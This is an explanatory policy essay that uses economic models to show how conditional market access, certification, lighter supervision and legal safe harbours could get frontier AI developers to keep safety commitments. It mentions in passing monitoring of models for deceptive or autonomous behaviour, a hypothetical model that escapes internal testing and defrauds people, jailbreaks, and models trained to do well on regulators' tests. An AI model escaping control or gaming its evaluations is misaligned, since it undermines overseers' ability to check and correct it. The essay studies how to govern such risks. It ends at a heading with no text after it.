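# Conditional access and certification as incentives for AI developers to keep safety commitments

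## What developers are promised, and in return for what

Conditional access and certification reward AI developers for safety with something other than money. Under conditional access, a government or another gatekeeper lets a developer deploy a model or enter a market only if it meets stated safety requirements. Under certification, an outside body finds that the developer or its model meets a published standard, and the developer can show that finding to customers, insurers and courts. Governments and trade bodies have used both for decades with medicines, electrical goods and freight. Policymakers are now trying to apply them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

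Conditional access and certification are meant to get AI developers to keep their safety commitments. A safety commitment is a developer's stated undertaking, voluntary or required by law, to test, secure, restrict or delay a model. Fifteen leading US AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them the next year (White House, 2024). Researchers later found that companies had kept such promises unevenly. A commitment is easy to make, and the difficulty starts when keeping it means spending money or losing time.

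### Why a bare pledge is weak

Safety testing takes up skilled staff and can delay a release by weeks. Restricting what a model will do drives away some paying users. A developer that keeps its pledge bears these losses, while much of the benefit, such as a prevented attack, goes to people who will never be its customers.

Competition adds to the pressure to skip safety tests. Suppose two developers are about to release similar models, and each still has six weeks of testing to do. If both finish the tests, neither loses ground. If only one does, the other has six weeks alone in the market. Each does better commercially by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them even if they would have preferred that both test. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies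 and also described a worry among US labs and policymakers that slowing down unilaterally would let China take the lead. Investors add to the pressure too, as Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on the AI narrative.

People inside the companies describe their position similarly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. They were asking the government to change the terms for all the companies at once.

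Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts this. He points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it complains of, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. But he agrees that regulation works by changing market incentives, rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. A pledge alone does not change those incentives.

### The White House accord of September 2026

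On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

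The signatories undertook to put four layers of control in place:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that problems get fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls from outside;
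- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the document creates no federal requirement, penalty or government certification process, and gives no agency the job of supervising compliance. It also leaves open who qualifies as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test and whether anyone outside the company will see the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

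The accord has no stated reward either, and the unstated ones are weak. A company might hope that signing will keep regulation away. But Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposes federal legislation anyway. A company that ignores the accord is therefore as free from regulation as one that follows it. A company might also hope to gain public trust. In a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, Zuckerberg wrote that the accord should give people more confidence in the labs' technology. But all six companies gained any such confidence on the day they signed, and since none of them has to publish an audit report, customers will struggle to tell which ones then kept their word.

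The administration has since added deadlines. Its officials met the six companies (with SpaceX in place of xAI) on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the timetable from the White House statement. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance. The deadlines make a lapse easier to spot, but CNA mentions no consequence for missing one.

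National Law Review treats the accord as a possible template for law, partly because the text leaves room for codifying its steps later, and partly because a duty to have working controls and independent tests may age better than detailed technical rules. That is a fair point about what the accord might become, but as an incentive in its present form it has a weakness. A lab faces no consequence for failing a test unless it must then fix the model or hold it back, a problem Rubio-Licht (2026) had identified in outside evaluation two weeks before the signing, in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools"; a reward that depends on the test result is one such tool.

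### Access, certificates and standing trust

The promisor is the party that offers the reward and must later deliver it. It can offer three kinds of reward, all familiar outside AI.

*Access* is permission to sell or deploy. In the United States, a company may not market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the evidence that it is safe and effective. The company's reward for running the trials is permission to sell the drug. For a frontier AI developer, the equivalent reward is permission to release a model.

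A *certificate* is evidence that the holder can show to others, such as the safety mark on a lamp or toaster. UL, a private American testing organisation, checks the product against a published standard and lets the manufacturer print the UL mark. Federal law does not generally require the mark on household appliances, but manufacturers pay for it because retailers and buyers look for it. A legislature can make a certificate more valuable by attaching a safe harbour, which is full or partial protection from legal liability for those who meet a stated standard.

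*Standing trust* is a status that brings ongoing lighter supervision. In customs authorities' trusted-trader schemes, for example, an importer that proves its supply chain is secure faces fewer border inspections. The benefit applies to every shipment, and customs can withdraw the status. A regulator could similarly review the next model from a frontier developer with a good record faster or in less depth.

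### Licence or certificate, reward or penalty

A licence is a permission that everyone in a trade needs. A company that sells an unapproved drug breaks the law even if the drug works. A lamp maker without a voluntary certificate, by contrast, breaks no law and loses only the buyers who care about certification. A licence therefore applies to even the most careless developer, whereas a voluntary certificate tends to attract developers that already come close to the standard. However, a standards body or a group of buyers can start a certificate without waiting for a law.

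A reward leaves a developer better off than it would be without the scheme, and a penalty leaves it worse off. Suppose a set of safeguards costs $20 million. If a government offers contracts worth $30 million in profit to developers that install them, a developer gains $10 million by complying and nothing by refusing. If the government instead fines developers $30 million for not installing them, a developer loses $20 million by complying and $30 million by refusing. Complying leaves the developer $10 million better off than refusing in both cases, so one that cared only about money would install the safeguards under either scheme.

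Developers will volunteer for contracts that reward them for keeping safety commitments, but they will lobby against a fine for breaking them. The reward costs the promisor most when every developer complies, whereas a fine that works perfectly is never paid. A fine also requires a body with legal power to impose it, while anyone with something to give can offer a reward.

All of these distinctions blur once refusal means exclusion from the market. If every large retailer declines to stock lamps without a voluntary safety mark, the mark works as a licence, even if no law requires it. The same would happen in AI if government buyers, cloud providers and insurers all insisted on one certificate. A government can produce a similar effect by law when it requires a licence for something developers used to do freely. It will describe the permission as a reward, but a developer that fails to get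 it will see a penalty, with some justification, because it is worse off than before the scheme began. Withdrawing access that a developer already has, as in the suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, also hurts the developer more than declining to grant it.

A scheme's name is a poor guide to how strongly it binds developers. Anyone designing one should ask what a developer can still do immediately after being refused. If it can still sell to most of the same customers, the scheme offers a bonus. If it can no longer do business, the scheme is in practice a licence, and the developer has a strong claim to the reasons, notice and appeal that people expect when a public authority shuts a business.

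### If-then commitments

Rewards for developers have to depend on some condition, and a fixed list of safeguards is a poor one for frontier AI. Heavy security wastes money if a model cannot do serious harm, and nobody knows exactly when models will become capable of it. The usual solution is an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place, and delays deployment or further development until it does. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, gives an example.

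The commitment begins with a tripwire, the capability that triggers the developer's duties. Here the tripwire is the ability to give a malicious person advice good enough for a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may deploy a model with this ability only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from extracting the advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that can't do both should neither deploy nor even store the model until it can. Because tests are imprecise, these duties can start when results suggest that the model is near the tripwire.

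One attraction is political, because people who expect the dangerous capability soon and people who expect it never to arrive can sign the same commitment. The second group expects to do little beyond the testing. By 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a policy of this kind, but the policies differed in precision. OpenAI's policy allowed it to deploy only models whose risk it scored "medium" or below after safeguards. Google DeepMind's policy listed capability levels and possible safeguards but didn't specify which safeguards went with which level. The companies have since revised their policies but kept the same basic form. Anthropic's still adds safeguards as models reach set thresholds, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* in September 2026.

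An if-then commitment covers only the developer's side of the bargain. A scheme of the kind at issue here adds a second conditional:

1. If the model has capability X, the developer puts safeguard Y in place.
2. If the developer has done so, or has shown that the model lacks X, the promisor delivers the reward.

The alternative in step 2 is necessary, since it would make no sense to deny the reward to a developer whose model is harmless. But a developer that earns the reward for finding nothing, and also saves the cost of Y, has good reason not to test very hard. The Carnegie Endowment warns that a model that seems to lack a capability in testing may show it when someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it more tools, so testers have to work hard to draw out its best performance.

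### The parties

Because of that temptation, a scheme needs a certifier, a public agency or private organisation that makes the finding in the developer's place. Recent US state laws and bills provide for government-approved private certifiers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). A certifier can give a false pass, by certifying a developer that does not meet the standard, or a false fail, by refusing one that does.

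The promisor can be a government, a standards body or a group of buyers. It may also be the certifier, as with drug approval, or it may rely on a separate certifier's findings. Withholding means refusing, suspending or limiting the reward because the conditions are judged unmet, and every conditional scheme depends on the promisor's readiness to do this. Non-delivery means failing to give the reward to a developer that met the conditions. Before spending anything, a developer will consider how likely each is. It has reason to act on the promise only if the promise is credible, meaning that the developer expects to get the reward if it complies and to lose it if it does not.

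Much of the reward's value depends on what rivals do. Permission to enter a market is worth less to a compliant developer if competitors can enter without it. Rivals may also help write the standard, as the signatories of the White House accord have agreed to do, and they share an interest in a standard that all of them can pass cheaply. Most of a certificate's commercial value comes from customers, provided they can see who holds one and have some idea of what it covers.

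The public has the most at stake but is not a party to the exchange. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who told NPR the day after the signing that frontier developers make unsafe decisions under the pressure of the race and that the American people bear the consequences. He proposed legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself.

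## Working out whether the promise is enough to change behaviour

A promise changes a developer's behaviour only if keeping the safety commitment benefits the developer more than the alternatives. Whoever makes the promise can estimate this before announcing it. The estimate will be rough, but it helps show which part of the scheme is weakest, which may not be the size of the reward.

### The developer's three options

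A developer that is offered access in return for safety can comply. It can also cheat, by applying for the reward without meeting the conditions, or it can stay out of the scheme. Its expected payoffs are:

- comply: dqV − c
- cheat: daV − rF
- stay out: U

The value of access, V, is the profit the developer would make if it were certain to get access immediately. The cost of compliance, c, includes testing, security and sales lost because of safeguards. The discount for delay, d, is between 0 and 1. If d is 0.9, access granted after months of review is worth 90% as much as access today.

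A complying developer gets the reward with probability q, which is below 1 if the certifier sometimes wrongly fails compliant developers or the promisor might not deliver. A developer that cheats gets the reward with probability a, which depends mainly on how often the certifier gives a false pass. The cheating developer also faces a penalty F, such as a fine, with probability r. U is what the developer earns by ignoring the scheme, perhaps by selling in another country or, if the scheme is voluntary, by selling the same model uncertified.

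This version assumes that a developer earns nothing if the promisor refuses it. In a voluntary scheme, the developer could still make some sales without certification, so the risk of refusal would matter somewhat less.

A developer does better by complying than by cheating when c is less than d(q − a)V + rF. Economists who study pollution control start from the simpler rule that a firm complies if the cost is no greater than the chance of inspection multiplied by the fine, which is the rF term alone. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) traces this rule to the economist Gary Becker. A conditional reward adds the d(q − a)V term, which is useful because fines have limits. Heyes notes that statutes often cap them, that severe but rare penalties can seem unfair, and that a firm cannot pay more than it owns.

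How much a reward encourages compliance depends on q − a, where q is the chance that a developer who complies gets the reward and a is the chance that one who cheats gets it. If a certifier passes everyone, q − a is zero, and even a very large reward gives developers no reason to comply.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures, with amounts in millions of dollars. Let V = 1,000, c = 400, d = 0.9, q = 0.9, a = 0.2 and U = 300, with no penalty for cheating (rF = 0). Complying is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1,000 − 400 = 410, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 180, and staying out is worth 300. The developer complies, but complying is worth only 110 more than staying out, even though the reward V is two and a half times the cost c.

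Now suppose the developer starts to doubt that it will get the reward, perhaps because an election is coming. Each 0.1 drop in q reduces the value of complying by 90. When q falls below about 0.78, the developer does better by leaving the scheme. It has no reason to cheat, since cheating is still worth only 180.

Suppose instead that *q* stays at 0.9 but the certifier becomes careless. Each increase of 0.1 in *a* adds 90 to the value of cheating. Once *a* passes about 0.46, cheating pays better than complying, so the developer stays in the scheme but skips the safety work.

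| Change to the example | Comply | Cheat | Stay out | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 410 | 180 | 300 | Comply |
| q falls to 0.7 | 230 | 180 | 300 | Stay out |
| a rises to 0.5 | 410 | 450 | 300 | Cheat |
| Both | 230 | 450 | 300 | Cheat |

Lax checking is therefore harder to notice than doubt about delivery. Developers who doubt the promise stop applying, so the promisor can see that its scheme is failing, but when checking is lax, applications keep coming and the number of certificates looks healthy. Heyes gives an example from American air pollution control, where regulators counted a source as compliant unless they had shown otherwise. In 1979 the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, estimated that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant really were.

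The remedies differ too. Tougher tests will not reassure a developer that doubts the promisor, and may drive it away if they also produce more false fails. A modest penalty can be enough to deter cheating. In the example with a = 0.5, an expected penalty of just over 40 restores compliance, such as a 10% chance of losing a little more than 400. The promisor could instead raise V above about 1,110, but this gets expensive when checking is very poor. With a = 0.8, V would have to exceed 4,400.

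The developer also partly controls the value of a, because a cheat can spend money on looking compliant. Heyes describes his own model in which polluters do this, for instance by adding clean but useless equipment for inspectors to sample. In that model, more frequent inspections lead firms to spend more on concealment and can increase pollution, while more thorough inspections lead them to spend less on it. A certifier of AI models might face the same choice between many quick tests and a few deep ones. A certifier that depends on developers for business may also be reluctant to look hard.

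### What rivals do to the calculation

So far the example has left out competitors. Suppose a rival releases a similar model without a certificate while the developer is waiting for certification, and signs up some of the customers. If that lowers V from 1,000 to 850, complying is worth about 289, and the developer leaves. In this example, any fall in V of more than 14% would make the developer leave.

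The same figures show how a reward can change the prisoner's dilemma between developers. Suppose two developers each earn 300 by shipping uncertified, whatever the other does. Complying is worth 410 to each if it expects the other to comply, but only 289 if it expects the other to ship uncertified. Both complying and both shipping uncertified are therefore stable outcomes, so a promisor may achieve more by getting the two to comply together than by offering either one a larger reward. This works only while releasing first and alone earns less than 410. Above that, each developer would do better to ship uncertified even if the other complied, and the original dilemma returns.

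Competition can also help a scheme if customers care about the certificate, because a certified rival then takes business from uncertified developers and lowers U. If U falls from 300 to 200, the developer will keep complying until q drops below about 0.67, so the scheme can tolerate more doubt about delivery.

But a very low U can lead a developer to cheat rather than leave. If the certificate becomes in effect a licence and U is close to zero, a developer that loses faith in the promise has no realistic option of leaving. With U at zero in the example, it switches to cheating once q falls below about 0.64. A government that makes certification compulsory therefore needs better checking than a voluntary scheme does, because developers that would have left a voluntary scheme may stay and cheat.

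### Repetition and the value of a good record

Frontier developers release new models often, so a developer's conduct now can affect how a regulator treats its next release. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington published an economic model of how a regulator could respond to past conduct in this way, to explain why American firms often obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small.

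The regulator in his model sorts firms into two groups. It inspects the first group rarely and fines violators lightly, and it inspects the second often and fines heavily. A firm in the first group that is caught violating moves to the second. A firm in the second group has some chance of moving back if an inspector finds it in compliance.

*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) gives an example of this. Compliance costs a firm 200 per period. In the lenient group, the chance of inspection is 20% and the fine is 50. In the strict group, the chance of inspection is 50% and the fine is 300, and a firm that passes an inspection has a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group. After each period, the game has a 90% chance of continuing.

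In the strict group the expected fine is 150, so violating would save a firm 50 in the current period. However, complying gives it a 45% chance of returning to the lenient group (a 50% chance of inspection times a 90% chance of return). A firm's expected costs over the rest of the game are about 277 lower in the lenient group than in the strict one. A 45% chance of that saving, reduced by the 10% risk that the game ends first, is worth about 112. This is more than the 50 it would save by violating, so the firm complies. Economists call this effect leverage, because the regulator gets more compliance than its fines alone would produce.

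In the model, lighter supervision lets some firms cheat, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to reward AI developers. Firms with very low compliance costs always comply and firms with very high costs never do, but those in between comply only until a good record moves them from the strict group to the lenient one. With the figures above, such a firm would spend about 69% of its time in the lenient group, violating the rule. That may be tolerable for a pollutant whose harm builds up slowly, but much less so for a dangerous model, where a single lapse could be very harmful. A regulator could reduce the paperwork for a trusted developer while still testing every new model for dangerous capabilities.

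Leverage also depends on how likely the firm thinks another period is. In the example, leverage disappears if that probability falls below about 49%. An AI developer that thought the next release would decide the race might care little about how a regulator would treat the one after it.

Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students at Purdue University, who chose repeatedly whether to comply and earned real money. In the strict group, with a compliance cost of 200, the model predicts that everyone will comply when the chance of return is 90% and that nobody will when it is 10%. Students violated in 37% of choices when the chance was 90% and in 49% when it was 10%, so they responded to the incentive, but far less sharply than the model predicts. The best explanation was that people make mistakes, and make fewer when mistakes cost more. Students playing for about $13 are a poor stand-in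 for a company's board, but the result is still a reason for a promisor to set the reward some margin above the point where compliance becomes worthwhile.

The evidence from real firms is thinner. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills that found regulators inspected violators more often for one or two quarters after a violation, as Harrington's model suggests. A study of Canadian petroleum storage sites found that inspections deterred later violations, but only slightly.

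There are other ways to explain why firms comply so often. *Regulatory dealing* models an agency that tolerates violations in one area to get more compliance in another. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note that researchers outside economics point to social norms and corporate culture, which a calculation of payoffs leaves out.

Regulators also rarely know what compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, argued that Harrington's results may not hold when firms differ or their costs are unknown. Frontier developers differ a good deal, and each has reason to exaggerate its costs to a promisor that is deciding how much to offer. Repeating the calculation for a range of costs is safer than trusting a single figure.

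### Three formal models of AI developers

Researchers have also modelled AI development itself. Three of these models are relevant to conditional rewards, but none includes the possibility that the promisor breaks its word, so they are more useful for thinking about V, c, U and penalties than about q.

**Voluntary commitments in a race.** *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models two developers racing for a large prize. In each round, a developer can work safely, which costs money and is slower, or unsafely, which is free and faster. An unsafe winner risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. The researchers simulate a population of developers that tend to copy the strategies that have earned the most.

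The outcome depends on how likely a disaster is. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, the model has three ranges. Above a disaster risk of about 78%, developers choose safety without any intervention. Below about 33%, unsafe work is better for developers both individually and as a group. Between the two, developers would be better off as a group if everyone worked safely, but each has an incentive to work unsafely. Punishing all unsafe work can help in this middle range, but it also suppresses risk-taking in the low-risk range, where risk-taking is beneficial under the model's assumptions.

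Han and colleagues then let the developers make a binding commitment to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. If one developer breaks it, its rival or an outside institution slows that developer down. A developer that refuses to commit is not punished. In the middle range, unsafe work is less common than under punishment alone, and low-risk innovation continues.

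One reason is that some developers in the model work safely only when their rival has also committed. A developer that refuses to commit can't exploit them, so it gains less by refusing. The result does not depend on this alone, since safety outcomes were similar when the researchers let those developers work safely with or without a commitment. Enforcement also matters, because some developers committed and then cheated when punishing a violator slowed the punisher as much as the violator.

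The result supports a voluntary scheme with real penalties for developers that join and break their word. But the model defines collective benefit narrowly. The developer loses its own gains in a disaster, but the payoffs don't include harm to the public, so a race that appears harmless in the model might be harmful to everyone else. The main analysis also has only two developers. According to Han and colleagues, the range in which developers choose safety unprompted disappears as more join the race.

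Han and colleagues also point out that a vaccine maker needs approval before it can collect its prize, while the winner of an AI race can usually deploy without approval. Conditional access would make AI more like vaccines in this respect, but the researchers leave that case to future work.

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) models a regulator that sets a minimum safety score and bars any AI model below it from deployment. Developers spend money to raise their models' scores and can't recover it if the regulator refuses them. If the regulator only sets a minimum score, each developer that takes part spends just enough to pass, and those for whom deployment is worth less than that amount don't take part.

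The proposed scheme adds a second reward. The regulator pairs the passing models at random and gives a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval, to the developer of the safer model in each pair. Both developers may deploy, but the chance of winning the premium gives each a reason to do more than the minimum.

Invented figures can illustrate the paper's formulas for evenly spread values. Suppose that the most any developer could gain is $1,000 million, that passing costs $500 million, and that one developer values the premium at $200 million. Its best choice is to spend about $555 million, which gives it a 55% chance of winning the premium. The premium also makes the scheme attractive to more developers. This one would take part if deployment were worth more than about $445 million to it, compared with $500 million if there were no premium.

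In simulations by Bornstein and colleagues, participation rose by up to about 15% compared with a minimum score alone, and spending on compliance rose by up to about 20%. The participation gain nearly disappeared when compliance was very cheap, because everyone joined anyway, or very expensive, because nobody did. The paper's abstract describes the 20% as a rise in "compliance rates", but the simulation measured spending, and the model doesn't specify how much safety that spending produces.

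These results come from invented distributions of company values, with no data from real developers. The model also assumes that the regulator can reduce safety to a single score and measure it accurately (q is 1 and a is 0 in the terms used earlier). To support their assumption that greater compliance costs more, the researchers trained image classifiers to identify gender and showed that adding faces from an under-represented racial group made the results fairer. This does not show what it costs to stop a frontier model from helping with a biological weapon.

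The second reward, a premium for the safer model, is probably the most useful idea here. A fixed standard gives developers no reason to exceed it, and a standard for frontier AI may be out of date within months. A premium gives them some reason to keep making their models safer, though it would also reward them for training their models to do well on the regulator's tests.

**Customers can pay for safety.** Both of those models need a regulator or a binding agreement. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, asks how much safety the market would produce without either. In Tsoy's model, one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency loses money or reputation. The provider and the agencies can each pay for further safety training, and each agency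 bargains separately with the provider over the price of access.

Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each gains an advantage over the others by having fewer accidents. But competition also lowers their profits, which reduces the return on safety spending, so total safety spending can fall. The provider may invest too little in safety because its work benefits every customer, but its fees recover only part of that benefit. The agencies would be willing as a group to pay for more safety work, but they have no way to do so because each bargains separately.

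A certificate backed by a group of buyers might fill that gap, if they agreed to pay more for a certified model. This is an inference from the result, since Tsoy's model contains no certificate. In that model, rules that set a minimum level of safety never reduce total safety investment, although weak rules could reduce it in an earlier model with one provider and one firm. Strict rules cut profits in Tsoy's model, which might slow adoption of the technology or drive the provider out of the market. A subsidy could raise both safety and profits, but it would need a source of funding.

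Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and similar firms, and considers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks. This limit matters for frontier AI because a travel agency has a commercial reason to pay for a chatbot that gives sound advice, but little reason to pay for one that a terrorist can't misuse. Customers are therefore unlikely to supply much of V for protection against catastrophic misuse, and a government would probably have to supply it through permission to deploy, legal protection or its own purchases.

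## Choosing what to offer

A government that wants developers to guard against catastrophic misuse can offer several rewards. Permission to deploy is worth the most to developers, but a government usually needs a new law to withhold it. Protection from lawsuits costs the treasury almost nothing, because the cost falls on people whom a certified model injures. A regulator can easily offer lighter supervision, but only if it already supervises developers. Public contracts, tax credits and awards meet less political resistance but probably influence the largest developers least.

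### Permission to deploy

Any developer that sells AI in a country values permission to keep selling it there. The public pays for the testing body's staff if the industry does not, and it waits longer for useful models while they are tested.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 introducing such a permission in two steps. According to the South African news site TechCentral, a new standards body would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for deceptive or autonomous behaviour. The body would have the US government's backing, funding from AI companies, and a board with a majority of independent experts. Hassabis took the idea from Finra, the industry-funded body that regulates Wall Street under government oversight. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the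 tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, wherever it came from and whether its weights were open or closed. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

Nearly all of the incentive comes from the second step. During the voluntary stage, a developer gives up as much as a month and gains some reputation. Hassabis thinks the reputation will be enough to attract developers, since being tested marks a lab as one that matters, and he called it a "prestige kind of asset". But a developer that stays out can sell the same model to the same customers. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission quoted by TechCentral, said that if compliance is voluntary, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". He argued that the Basel banking committee and similar international bodies succeeded because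 those who ignored them faced consequences.

Hassabis's answer to this is that his tests are meant to become compulsory, but it is uncertain whether they would. The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the plan, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. But Sriram Krishnan, who was the White House's senior AI adviser until June, had said that "there will not be an FDA for AI". Developers who believe him have little reason to volunteer for the tests.

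Congress could skip voluntary commitments and require safety measures by law. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The senators had not published a text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. The draft would also override state AI laws. Developers badly want this, but it would not reward safety because every developer would get it, careful or not.

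Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act goes much further. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to authorise any AI company valued at $1 billion or more before it could do business. Smaller AI companies would need a charter from a new federal authority. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. Developers would also need federal approval for each high-risk system, after demonstrating its safety in an isolated government facility. Jayapal released the proposal as a framework on 1 October and has not yet introduced it as a bill.

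The Senate draft and the charter differ most when the regulator is slow or short of staff. If the regulator does nothing, a power to block lets a model go on sale, while a duty to get approval keeps it off the market. A power to block therefore suits a government that expects most models to be harmless. A duty to get approval is safer if a single bad release could be disastrous, but it can delay compliant developers for longer, which makes the reward less valuable.

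Jayapal's charter is also weak as a safety incentive because many of its conditions are unrelated to safety. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. It would have to recognise unions, give a union representative a board seat and stay out of search and social media. Each of these rules may have good reasons behind it, but a developer with excellent safeguards and its own data centres would be refused, and a developer that expects refusal anyway gains nothing from better safeguards. The charter also lasts ten years, which makes it a poor way to reward conduct that changes with every model, so most of the incentive would have to come from the approval of individual systems.

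Whoever controls deployment can misuse that power. Critics of the Hassabis plan had in mind the export controls that forced Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 in June. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" for use against any company that becomes inconvenient. Supporters of licensing can reply that a published test and a right to go to court leave officials less discretion than they have now. They have a point, but TechCentral points out that the Hassabis plan would leave the export-control powers in place. If a government wants developers to rely on its permission, it has to give up, or at least narrow, its other ways of switching a model off.

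China already makes public deployment conditional. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The agency had listed about 300 services by the end of 2024, so the requirement did not prevent a large market from forming. However, the assessment deals largely with what a model will say, including on political subjects. Conditional access can evidently get many developers to meet a requirement, but it improves only the things that are assessed.

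### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes certifying countries instead of companies. An international organisation would set minimum standards for how states regulate AI and certify the states that meet them. Participating states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

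Aviation has a similar arrangement. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates foreign aviation regulators, and airlines from a country whose regulator fails can't open new routes to the United States. This arrangement is attractive for AI because each state would supervise its own developers, so an international body would not have to inspect private laboratories. Governments would resist such inspections for reasons of security and commercial secrecy.

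Only governments acting together could offer this reward, and it would matter most to states that export a lot or depend on imported chips. The public in participating countries would pay through lost trade. Tracing AI through a supply chain would be difficult, because a customs officer can see where a circuit board came from but not which model helped design it. Banning the sale of AI services from an uncertified country or controlling chips would be simpler.

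Certifying countries also gives each developer little incentive, because its own conduct barely affects whether its country passes. A careful company loses access if its country fails, while a careless one in a certified country keeps access unless the national regulator catches the company. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the certificate creates almost no difference between q and a for a single company. It can give a government a reason to regulate, but the national regulator must then supply the incentives for each developer.

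### Protection from lawsuits

Tort law lets people sue for injuries and losses that others wrongfully cause. In the United States it is mostly state law, so a state legislature can promise certified developers some protection from these suits, but only in cases where that state's law applies. Congress could offer the same protection nationally.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes the fullest version of this bargain. A government commission would license private certifiers, and developers could choose to have one audit their safety and security every year. A developer that passed would get a safe harbour from all tort claims arising from other people's misuse of its models, such as a fraud victim's claim against the company whose model wrote the fraudster's emails.

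Ball attaches several limits:

- The safe harbour would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the certifier could withdraw it for non-compliance.
- The developer would stay liable for harm from its own use of a model, for instance if a model under internal test escaped and began defrauding people.
- Civil rights, consumer protection and other statutes would still apply.
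- If the government revoked a certifier's licence, every developer which that certifier had approved would lose its protection.

The last of these is meant to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient certifier, since one developer's disaster could end the others' protection. It should have some effect, but a developer that did everything right can also lose its reward because of a competitor, so a cautious company would value the promise less.

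Ball argues for the safe harbour by comparing AI with other basic technologies. If a caller defrauds someone, the victim cannot sue the phone company. An electricity company is liable if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but not if a customer misuses the current. Intelligence has even more uses than electricity, so almost any misuse of it is foreseeable in some sense, and a developer could be liable for an enormous range of other people's conduct. Ball adds that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first real safety standards, in whatever order lawsuits arrived.

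The comparison is weaker than it looks, because many of these industries are, as Ball acknowledges, among the most heavily regulated in the American economy, whereas his scheme is voluntary. An AI developer can also often tell what a customer is doing with its product, which an electricity company can't. Ball's list of safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), and he says only the developer could take primary responsibility for these tasks. That seems a good reason to leave the developer some liability for doing them badly.

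### Does immunity undo the incentive?

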